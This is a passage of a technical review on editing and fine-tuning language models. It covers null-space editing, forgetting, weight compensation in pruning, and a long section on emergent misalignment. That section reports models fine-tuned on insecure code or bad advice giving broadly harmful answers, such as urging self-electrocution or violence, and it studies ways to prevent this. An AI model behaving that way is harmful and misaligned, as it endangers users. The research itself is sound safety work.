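BetaEdit depends on each edit having a different subject. When Liu and colleagues attached edits to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the keys for different edits overlapped heavily. Protecting earlier edits then gave only 54.7 per cent success in Llama-3-8B after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits.

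### Free directions run out

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projector after every round of editing. They take the part of the newly edited keys that lies in the free space, find its main directions Q, and remove them:

new P = P − QQᵀ

In the two-dimensional example, the edit for (1, 1) uses the only free direction, (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves P = 0, so the next edit can't change anything. Real matrices have more free directions, but still a limited number. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each key has 8,960 numbers. If every new key is independent of those already protected, each edit uses up one direction, so exact protection would allow fewer than 8,960 edits.

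The practical version of EvoEdit saves room by ignoring small overlaps between new keys and the free space. This makes the protection approximate, but Lyu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error in P. They report that EvoEdit retains edits much better than earlier methods at up to 10,000 edits and runs up to 3.5 times as fast, partly because it decomposes only the few new keys each time.

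Protecting more kinds of knowledge also leaves less room. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, measure the conflict between two domains at a layer as

conflict = 1 − (number of shared free directions) / (number in the smaller free space)

Suppose each key has 100 numbers, and protecting mathematics leaves 60 free directions while protecting code leaves 50. The two may share as few as 10, which gives a conflict of 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. MuEdit arranges the domains so that neighbouring ones conflict as little as possible. Where the conflict remains high, it makes room for new edits by no longer protecting the weakest directions of one domain. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem of a narrow sample simply by protecting everything.

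### Merging edits from several parties

Several hospitals might want to correct one shared model without showing each other their edits. If each sends a server a protected update DᵢP, one might expect the merged update to be protected too. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, show why this can fail. An existing rule, CollabEdit, multiplies each update by a weight matrix Mᵢ calculated from that party's keys, so the change to the preserved outputs becomes

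sum of DᵢPMᵢK₀

The projector P maps the preserved keys K₀ to zero, but PMᵢK₀ can be nonzero. For example, if Mᵢ turns the preserved key (1, 0) into (1, 0.2), P maps that to (0, 0.2), and the output shifts.

Sugawara and Okada tested several ways of making 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, either in one place or split among ten parties. The last column shows how large the part of the update outside the free space is relative to the whole update.

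| Method | Edits that succeeded | Neighbouring answers kept | Update outside the free space |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit in one place | 97.1% | 64.4% | about 0 |
| MEMIT in one place | 90.8% | 64.4% | 26.6% |
| AlphaEdit, merged with CollabEdit's rule | 79.7% | 60.2% | 14% |
| AlphaEdit, simple average | 31.2% | 77.2% | about 0 |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% | about 0 |

A simple average keeps the protection, because multiplying an update by a single number doesn't change its direction. But it shrinks each party's edit to a tenth of its size, and most of the edits fail.

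In FedAlphaEdit, each party sends its update together with PAᵢP, a summary of its keys within the free space. The server uses the summary to undo the inverse in that party's formula, then applies one inverse for all the edits together:

merged ΔW = [sum of ΔWᵢ(PAᵢP + βI)] × (sum of PAᵢP + βI)⁻¹

If the parties edit a single layer once, this method gives the same result as editing everything in one place. For GPT-2 XL, each party has to send 819 megabytes of summaries per round. The method doesn't guarantee privacy, because the server may be able to recover key directions when a party has made only a few edits.

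When the two methods were applied in one place, MEMIT put a substantial part of its update outside the free space, yet the model kept as many neighbouring answers as it did with AlphaEdit. Staying inside the free space is evidently a poor predictor of whether neighbouring facts are preserved. The projector was still useful, because more edits succeeded with AlphaEdit.

### Constraining the output probabilities

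Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, constrain the model's output instead of the direction of the edit. They fine-tune one MLP matrix to minimise

loss = shortfall of the new answer + 0.6 × change among other answers + 1.2 × change elsewhere in the prompt

The shortfall is zero once each token of the new answer has a probability of at least 0.85. The second term is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of all other tokens, with each set rescaled to sum to 1. The last term is the ordinary KL divergence at positions in the edit prompt that do not predict the new answer.

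Suppose a model gives Messi's team as Paris Saint-Germain with probability 0.6, Barcelona with 0.3 and Inter Miami with 0.1. If an edit raises Inter Miami to 0.85, KLOD pushes the other two towards 0.10 for Paris Saint-Germain and 0.05 for Barcelona, which keeps their ratio at two to one. Standard fine-tuning does not constrain how the remaining 0.15 is divided, and it keeps pushing Inter Miami towards 1.

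The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits. LocFT-BF is a similar fine-tuning method without KLOD's two preservation terms. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Unrelated predictions kept | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
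| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

KLOD did much less damage, but more than half of the unrelated predictions still changed, and fewer edits carried over to paraphrases. In Qwen2.5-7B, it preserved only 29.5 per cent of the unrelated predictions. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that KLOD reduces changes to unrelated predictions but does not eliminate them.

The comparison also favours KLOD because it trains on all 3,000 edits together in several passes, while AlphaEdit receives them in batches of 100. A developer whose corrections arrive over several months would have to store the old ones and retrain on the growing list to get the same benefit.

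KLOD's loss accounts for the whole downstream network because it compares final probabilities. But it compares them only on the edit prompts, so it gives no guarantee for other text. Still, KLOD drifted less than two other methods on unrelated prompts, where the KL divergence from the original model at the answer positions was 1.1 with KLOD, 4.8 with AlphaEdit and 10.1 with LocFT-BF.

### Leaving the weights alone

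A developer can also store edits outside the original weights. SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps a list of edits and uses a classifier to decide whether a request falls within the scope of one of them. If it does, a smaller second model answers using the stored edit. Otherwise the original model answers. GRACE stores activations together with replacement outputs, and substitutes the replacement when a new activation is close enough to a stored one. Liu and colleagues group these methods with others, such as MELO and WISE, that put new facts in small trainable modules.

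When a request does not trigger the memory, the original network performs exactly the same calculation as before, however many edits the memory holds. This is a stronger guarantee than projection offers, but its usefulness depends on how accurately the trigger ignores unrelated requests. If it wrongly responds to one in 1,000 of them, a service that receives a million a day will mishandle 1,000. A stricter trigger reduces these errors but misses more requests that paraphrase the edit or involve its consequences.

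The memory also grows with the number of edits, and every request needs an extra check. The second model or module takes up extra space and needs computation whenever it is used. Entries based on activations are specific to one version of the model, so the developer may have to rebuild them after an update.

Retrieving the new facts and adding them to the prompt also leaves the weights unchanged. In Ren and colleagues' tests, this method handled the consequences of edits far better than AlphaEdit but was slower.

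### From one matrix to the whole network

Liang and colleagues point out that AlphaEdit's guarantee applies to the edited matrix. It extends to the model's answer only if the matrix produces the same output as before the edit at every token of the text.

One unprotected token voids the projector's guarantee, because attention carries information from one position to later ones. If 99.9 per cent of tokens are fully protected and failures are independent, the chance that a text of 1,000 tokens contains no unprotected token is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Many of the remaining texts may still get the same answer, since later components need not react strongly to a small shift.

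Editing several layers adds another difficulty, because the projector for a higher layer protects keys from the original model. If an edit lower down changes the stream, the same text can produce a different key at the higher layer, which the projector may not protect. Sugawara and Okada found a related problem when merging edits, because each party had calculated its higher-layer keys after making only its own changes lower down. The merged update differed from the one calculated in one place by 45 per cent of its size when five layers were edited, but by less than 2 per cent when only one was.

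Perfect protection can also preserve outputs that should change. If the sample includes a sentence about Messi living in Paris, the projector keeps the matrix's output for that sentence, although updating his home to Miami may require changing that output.

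## Why does narrow fine-tuning change behaviour elsewhere, and what prevents it?

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change unrelated behaviour in two ways. The first is forgetting, where the updates overwrite weights that an old ability depends on, or make the model stop using the ability. Preventing this means protecting what the model already has. The second is broad generalisation, where the updates strengthen a general trait that the examples only implied. For example, a model trained to give bad financial advice may also give harmful answers on other subjects. To prevent this, training has to limit what the model learns.

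Both problems can occur even when the developer makes no mistake. Training reduces the error on the new examples, and an ordinary training objective measures behaviour only on those examples.

### Forgetting at two speeds

A model may stop doing something but keep most of the underlying ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of behaviour and the loss of ability separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much as one idea can have several wordings. They then continued training on text that used only some of the expansions, for instance three out of six.

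The deleted expansions' share of the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero, but the models could still interpret them. When a deleted expansion appeared earlier in a text, the models predicted the continuation almost as well as possible, and their internal vectors still represented it as equivalent to the expansions in use. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

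The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, helps explain the gap. If a weight moves 0.01 per step and always in the same direction, it takes 100 steps to move a distance of 1. If the direction is random, it takes about 10,000 steps, because random moves mostly cancel. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed when the direction is constant and quadruples it when the direction is random.

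Luo and colleagues found that the time until a behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1 divided by the learning rate, while the time until its representation decayed was proportional to 1 divided by the square of the learning rate. They conclude that training removes the behaviour directly, while the representation decays through accumulated noise. When they changed the loss to stop penalising tokens that were already unlikely enough, the push against deleted expansions ended early, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

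A transformer trained on English and French showed a similar gap when its training continued in English only. It stopped writing French long before the hundredth step, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. If French text was added back before the representations deteriorated, the model recovered the language immediately, but later it relearned French much less well. The evidence from larger models is weaker, since the gap appeared only in some cases in code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The main experiments also narrow what a model does without teaching it anything new, so the timing may differ in ordinary fine-tuning.

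A drop in a benchmark score after a short round of fine-tuning may therefore be easy to reverse with a few examples from the earlier training data, while the same drop after a long round may not be. For the same reason, a short round of training against a dangerous ability may only hide it.

### Pulling weights back towards their old values

Penalising any distance from the old weights can slow the drift. When Luo and colleagues penalised every weight equally, the models could keep their representations of the deleted expansions, although they stopped producing the expansions just as quickly as they had without the penalty. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, could make the representations disappear sooner.

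Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, pulls harder on the weights that matter more to the old task. It minimises

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive performance on the old task is to that weight. It is the squared slope of the old model's log-probability of the answer with respect to the weight, averaged over examples of the old task. These averages are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix.

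The penalty approximates the rise in the old task's loss. At the end of training the slope of that loss is close to zero, so the rise depends mainly on the squared distance from the old weights. Suppose a new task needs two weights to rise by a total of 1, and their F values are 9 and 1. Raising each by 0.5 gives a sum of 9 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.5. Raising the more sensitive weight by 0.1 and the other by 0.9 gives the lowest possible sum, 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.9.

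The formula treats each weight separately, so it can penalise harmless changes. If the old task depends only on the difference between two weights, raising both by the same amount doesn't affect the task, but the penalty still discourages it. F also becomes less accurate as the weights move away from the values they had when the developer computed it. For a general language model, the "old task" is everything the model could do before, so the examples used to compute F will leave something out. Methods that protect a sample of keys from an edit have the same weakness.

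### Freezing layers and training adapters

A developer can also freeze some layers so that fine-tuning doesn't change their weights. Layers before the first trainable one then produce the same outputs for a given input as they did before fine-tuning. Frozen layers after it keep their weights but receive different inputs, so their outputs can still change.

Adapters freeze all the original weights and train a small addition. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains 65,536 (2 × 4,096 × 8). Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but while it is in place, BA acts on every input. Having few trainable weights therefore does not keep the change in behaviour small.

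*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined where the changes occur by comparing the original and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between the two versions, measured by CKA, stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 of 64, then fell to 0.94 by the last layer. In OLMo2-13B, the weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. However, Li and colleagues found that how much a layer changes is a weak indicator of its importance.

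Zhao and colleagues then placed adapters in different fifths of the network. OLMo2-7B did best with adapters in the second fifth from the input, scoring 37.5 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 28 per cent when adapters covered all layers. The gain was 3 percentage points in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. These gains are probably somewhat too large because they come from the best of several placements.

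They also argue that training the middle layers reduces forgetting, but the evidence is slight. On two sets of prompts, perplexity was 14.54 and 13.60 with adapters in the middle layers, and 14.70 and 13.76 with adapters in all layers. These differences are about 1 per cent, and perplexity on a few prompts is a weak measure of whether a model has kept a particular ability. Freezing the components that two tasks share, as Li and colleagues did, is a more direct approach.

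### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a quick way to make money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

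*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws alone could not explain it. The measured rate of misalignment also depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but 6 per cent on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

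### How common is it?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, using two random seeds. They compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The comparison with secure code matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

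GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both seeds, and three more did so with one. Larger models generally showed a stronger effect, but the correlation of 0.67 came mostly from the few models above 200 billion parameters.

The low rate seems specific to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. However, the test asks about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training, so part of this effect may be the trained behaviour itself.

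Domingues and colleagues avoided this overlap by removing test questions from the same domain as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If deceptive answers rise from 50 to 70 per cent, the shift is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The table shows the average shift over behaviours and data sets.

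| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |

For 12 of the data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly shifted. Emergent misalignment is therefore fairly common in models well below 200 billion parameters when the training data go beyond insecure code. For insecure code alone, the average misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions was zero, roughly as Schreiber and Goldstein's results would suggest, but those questions missed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

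The table shows no clear relation to model size, but it includes no model above 70 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the largest models are more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Chua and colleagues (2025) found misalignment of about 42 per cent in Qwen3-32B after medical training and at most 9 per cent in Qwen3-8B. In the table, however, Qwen3-8B shifted slightly more than Qwen3-32B.

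Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Ministral-3-14B, which changed the most, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because its unusual architecture meant that the adapters reached the attention weights of only 16 of its 64 layers.

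### Does it appear late in training?

Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight versions of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly misaligned. In the seven runs where training on insecure code caused misalignment, this version had already learned 93 per cent of the trained skill on average, and at least 90 per cent in five of the runs. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has mostly learned the task.

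"Late" here means late in learning the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost mastered writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, and became misaligned soon afterwards. The difference at step 8 was not significant, but a test with 720 completions could miss a small change.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried on one model gave clearly safer behaviour at a similar training loss. These results suggest a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned, though they did not test the large models in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect most consistently.

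The trade-off was much worse for medical advice. Misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39 per cent of the task on average, and no model could keep 90 per cent of the skill without becoming misaligned. Early stopping seems to work best when the training data differ greatly in meaning from the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

Early stopping can also leave a problem that shows up under adversarial prompts. When Schreiber and Goldstein used such prompts, an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but an early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its copy trained on secure code. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3 per cent of the default, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

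### Removing a persona subspace during training

If training on bad advice in one domain makes a model harmful in others, the domains may share an internal representation. Nadaf looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded the differences in the residual stream. The main directions of these differences form a small "persona subspace" that represents what kind of speaker is talking.

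In each of four domains, one researcher kept four directions out of 5,120. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice and removed the persona subspace from the residual stream at every training step.

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers | Trained bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
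| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed | 27.5% | not given |

The random control shows that removing four arbitrary directions is not enough, but those directions probably carried much less of the model's activity, so removing them was a milder intervention. A bigger problem for using the method is that the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give (last column). The experiment therefore doesn't show that one can keep a narrow behaviour while preventing its broad effects.

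Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size made none misaligned. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, cut misalignment by just 36 per cent. By then, the model may have had other ways of producing misaligned answers.

Nadaf also tried to stop the weights from learning to write into the subspace, without removing the subspace from the stream. Misalignment was 26.6 per cent with this constraint and 26.7 per cent without it. One likely reason is that changing an earlier layer alters the input to later layers, and their original weights can still turn that input into a persona signal.

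These results come from one researcher and one model. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also reduced misalignment by projecting out a persona direction in models of two other sizes. But when they pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent. They suggest the training compensated for the push.

### BLOCK-EM

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a gentler constraint that leaves most of the narrow behaviour intact. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's vector as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the features at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on bad financial advice. They kept 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened and reduce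 it in the misaligned model when weakened, or that had the same effects with strengthening and weakening swapped.

During a new round of fine-tuning, they penalise these features only when they move in the harmful direction:

penalty = average over tokens of [sum of max(0, z − z₀)² + sum of max(0, z₀ − z)²]

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × penalty

Here z is a feature's current strength and z₀ is its strength in the original model on the same text. The first sum covers features that are harmful when they increase, and the second covers those that are harmful when they decrease. If a feature in the first sum has z₀ = 2, a rise to 5 adds (5 − 2)² = 9 to the penalty, and a fall to 1 adds nothing.

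With no penalty, training on bad financial advice produced 40 per cent misaligned answers on a separate set of test prompts. Raising the penalty weight (λ) to 1,000 reduced this to 21 per cent. Raising it to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20 without the penalty, misalignment barely changed, at 38 per cent. Raising λ with those layers frozen reduced it to 3 per cent, while incoherence stayed near its original level.

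Penalising the same 20 features also worked in other domains, including health, law and insecure code. Averaged over six domains, the reduction reached about 90 to 95 per cent at high values of λ. At one setting, it was 93 per cent, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the trained behaviour fell by 4.1 per cent relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, worked only partly at best. Selecting features by their effect on behaviour is therefore important to the result.

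Unlike Nadaf's projection, BLOCK-EM preserved the narrow bad behaviour, possibly because it removes less. It only discourages growth in 20 features at one layer. The studies used different models, so other explanations are possible.

### Why the behaviour returns

These results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. The model learns a new way to produce the misaligned behaviour, whereas self-repair happens while the weights stay fixed.

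The penalty doesn't directly affect the layers after layer 20, but misalignment returned even when those layers were frozen, so the new route didn't require changes to them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ran the misaligned model and replaced its layer-20 vector with the original model's vector for each token it generated. This removed the misalignment, which suggests that the harmful signal was already present at layer 20.

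The best-supported explanation is that layers up to the twentieth learned to use other features. A new search found more features that could control misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during long training. The original features might also have changed meaning during training. The autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's vectors well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

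A developer who uses BLOCK-EM should test for misalignment throughout training, because a penalty that works for one pass through the data may not work for five. Repeating the search for features during training might help, but each search requires many trial interventions.

### Why does narrow data generalise so broadly?

Nadaf compares two explanations. On the inference account, bad advice is evidence about the kind of author who would write it. Training on such advice shifts the model's representation of the author, which the model uses on every topic, so its behaviour changes everywhere. On the accumulation account, training changes whichever weights reduce the loss, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour. Emergent misalignment may also be partly forgetting, in which fine-tuning weakens the effects of safety training and older patterns return.

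Good evidence supports a shared representation. Nadaf found his persona subspace before the harmful training, and adding it to the model was enough to cause misalignment. Features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found using financial advice worked in six other domains. But a shared representation fits either account, because training could strengthen it without the model making anything like an inference about the author.

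The security-course control with GPT-4o is the clearest evidence for the inference account, because the code was the same and only its apparent purpose changed. Nadaf could not reproduce this difference in a smaller model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational version. The first training step favoured misaligned answers slightly more with insecure code than with the educational version, but a step on harmless chat favoured them more than either.

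If the inference account is right, bad advice in several domains should also be stronger evidence about an author than the same amount in one. Nadaf found a small effect of this kind in the probabilities of misaligned answers. The answers themselves were misaligned 26.9 per cent of the time after training on four domains, against an average of 15.4 per cent after training on one, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

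A general change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more efficiently than one confined to a single domain, and that the general solution is more stable. This would explain why ordinary training favours the general solution, whether or not the shared representation describes an author.

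Forgetting may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted answers, so bad content is evidently not always necessary. But Domingues and colleagues' controls with good answers hardly shifted, and Nadaf caused misalignment without changing any weights.

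On Schreiber and Goldstein's ten-point scale, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment score of DeepSeek-V3.1 by an average of 3.7 points more than secure code did. For the base version, which had not yet had instruction and safety training, the difference was 1.8 points and was significant with only one of the two seeds. Losing safety training may therefore explain part of the effect in the finished model, but it cannot explain the smaller effect in the base version, if that effect is real.

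## How can the remaining weights be adjusted to make up for a change?

If a developer deletes or rounds some of a network's weights, adjusting the others can often make up for part of the resulting error, because a layer's inputs tend to be correlated. When two inputs usually rise and fall together, a larger weight on one can compensate for a missing weight on the other. The developer calculates the adjustment from a sample of inputs to the network, called the calibration data.

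Most research on adjusting the remaining weights concerns compression, which makes a model smaller or reduces the computation it needs. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers. Quantisation rounds numbers so that they can be stored in fewer bits.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

The standard formula comes from Hassibi and Stork's 1992 paper *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. Earlier methods deleted the smallest weights, or those whose individual removal seemed to raise the error least. Optimal Brain Surgeon also calculates how every remaining weight should change to make up for the deletion.

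The derivation is simplest for one output of a layer, which is a weighted sum of the inputs x. If the weights change by δ, the output changes by δᵀx. The average squared change over the calibration data is

error = ½ × δᵀHδ, where H = 2 × average of xxᵀ

H is the Hessian, a table that records how the error grows when any two weights change together. Deleting weight number i means that δᵢ must equal −wᵢ, while the other entries of δ are free. At the lowest error, a small change to any free weight makes no difference, so Hδ must be zero everywhere except in position i. This makes δ a multiple of column i of the inverse, H⁻¹, and the condition on δᵢ determines which multiple:

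δ = −(wᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × column i of H⁻¹

lowest error = wᵢ² / (2 × [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

H describes how the inputs vary together. Column i of its inverse contains, up to a common factor, the coefficients that best predict input i from the other inputs. The update multiplies these coefficients by the deleted weight and adds the results to the other weights. The remaining error comes from the part of input i that can't be predicted from the others. ROME's formula uses the same kind of inverse.

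The formula is exact for a single linear layer. Hassibi and Stork applied it to whole networks, where it is an approximation that assumes training has reached a minimum and the changes are small. On three small rule-learning problems, their method cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4, with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. They also tested it on a nine-weight network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In their main example, the two older methods each deleted a weight the network needed, and further training could not repair the damage.

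### An example with two inputs

Suppose a layer's output is x₁ + x₂, so both weights are 1. On the calibration data, both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Deleting the second weight removes x₂ from the output, which gives an average squared error of 1.

H has 2 on its diagonal and 1.6 elsewhere, and the second column of its inverse is (−1.11, 1.39). The update is therefore −(1 / 1.39) × (−1.11, 1.39) = (0.8, −1), which raises the first weight to 1.8. The error is now x₂ − 0.8x₁, and its average square is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

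If the correlation on new data is r instead of 0.8, the compensated layer's squared error is 1.64 − 1.6r. With no correlation it is 1.64, which is worse than leaving the first weight alone. Compensation helps only while r is above 0.4. A smaller adjustment, to 1.4, gives up some of the benefit but is less risky:

| Correlation on new data | First weight stays at 1 | First weight 1.8 | First weight 1.4 |
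|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.64 | 1.16 |

Adding a constant to the diagonal of H before inverting it shrinks the adjustment in this way. A constant of 2 would give the weight of 1.4. Current methods add such a constant, but it is usually small and mainly serves to keep the inverse stable.

Full compensation was also too strong for pruned recurrent networks, in which units feed back to one another. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) kept each connection with a probability p that depended on its importance, and divided the surviving weights by p. A weight with a one-in-four chance of survival therefore became four times as strong if it survived, which preserves its average strength. The networks needed this strengthening to perform well on eight cognitive tasks,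 but they did best with less than the theoretical amount.

The method also kept, on average, about 6 percentage points more of the original performance than a version of Optimal Brain Surgeon adapted to recurrent networks. With 80 per cent of the connections removed, the adapted version performed at or near chance, perhaps partly because its formula assumes small changes.

### Compressing a language model layer by layer

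For a model with 8 billion weights, the full Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. Frantar and Alistarh made the method practical in 2022 by treating each layer as a separate problem, as Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains*. The Hessian for a layer then depends only on that layer's inputs. With 4,096 inputs, it has about 17 million entries and is the same for every output of the layer.

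SparseGPT uses an efficient approximation of this procedure to delete weights and update the rest. Wanda, which needs less computation, ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its input, and leaves the surviving weights unchanged. GPTQ, which *Radio* (Young, 2025) also traces back to Optimal Brain Surgeon, compensates for rounding. In the example above, if rounding lowers the second weight from 1 to 0.75, the first should rise by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

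The same idea works for whole neurons. *CORP* (2026) predicts the outputs of the removed neurons from those of the remaining ones, then builds the prediction into the next matrix and its bias, a constant added to the output. If P stands for the removed neurons, S for the surviving ones and B for the prediction coefficients, then

new weights for S = old weights for S + (old weights for P) × B

This restores the layer's output exactly only if the next matrix maps B's prediction error to zero. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a similar reconstruction that works with any rule for choosing which neurons to remove.

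Compressing one layer at a time leaves some error uncorrected. In the procedure that Williams and colleagues describe, each layer's calibration inputs come from layers that are already compressed. The update keeps the layer's response to those altered inputs close to what the original weights would have given, but it is not meant to recover the original model's output, so errors from earlier layers pass through.

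### Dependence on the calibration data

*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that the outcome of pruning may depend on as few as 128 to 256 texts. Earlier studies found that the choice of texts made little difference, but the paper attributes that finding to averaging over general benchmarks, which hides losses in particular abilities.

Williams and colleagues tested this in two specialised fields by removing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. SparseGPT kept 72.9 per cent of the original accuracy on legal questions and 75.3 per cent on biomedical ones. Their own method, MixCal, kept 88.6 and 86.5 per cent when half of the calibration texts came from the relevant field, and general performance was similar. The field-specific texts came from the training portions of benchmarks also used in the tests, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the question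 format. SparseGPT also uses H to choose which weights to delete, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compensation.

Using a larger calibration set or limiting how far the weights can move reduces the risk of fitting accidental correlations. *COEC* (2026) found that an unrestricted least-squares update could fit a small sample too closely and generalise unstably. Its method only rotates the remaining weight matrix and rescales its main directions.

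A compensated model can also look better than it is if the test resembles the calibration data. *SARATHI* (Behera, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses only the weights to choose which neurons to remove, and uses 128 texts only to compensate. With 30 per cent removed from LLaMA-2-13B, it reports a perplexity of 5.85 on WikiText-2, compared with 6.27 for an older method. But its model answered only 62.6 per cent of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 66.8 per cent for the older method. Its default calibration texts also came from WikiText-2, which may have contributed to the lower perplexity.

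### Restoring the size or the average

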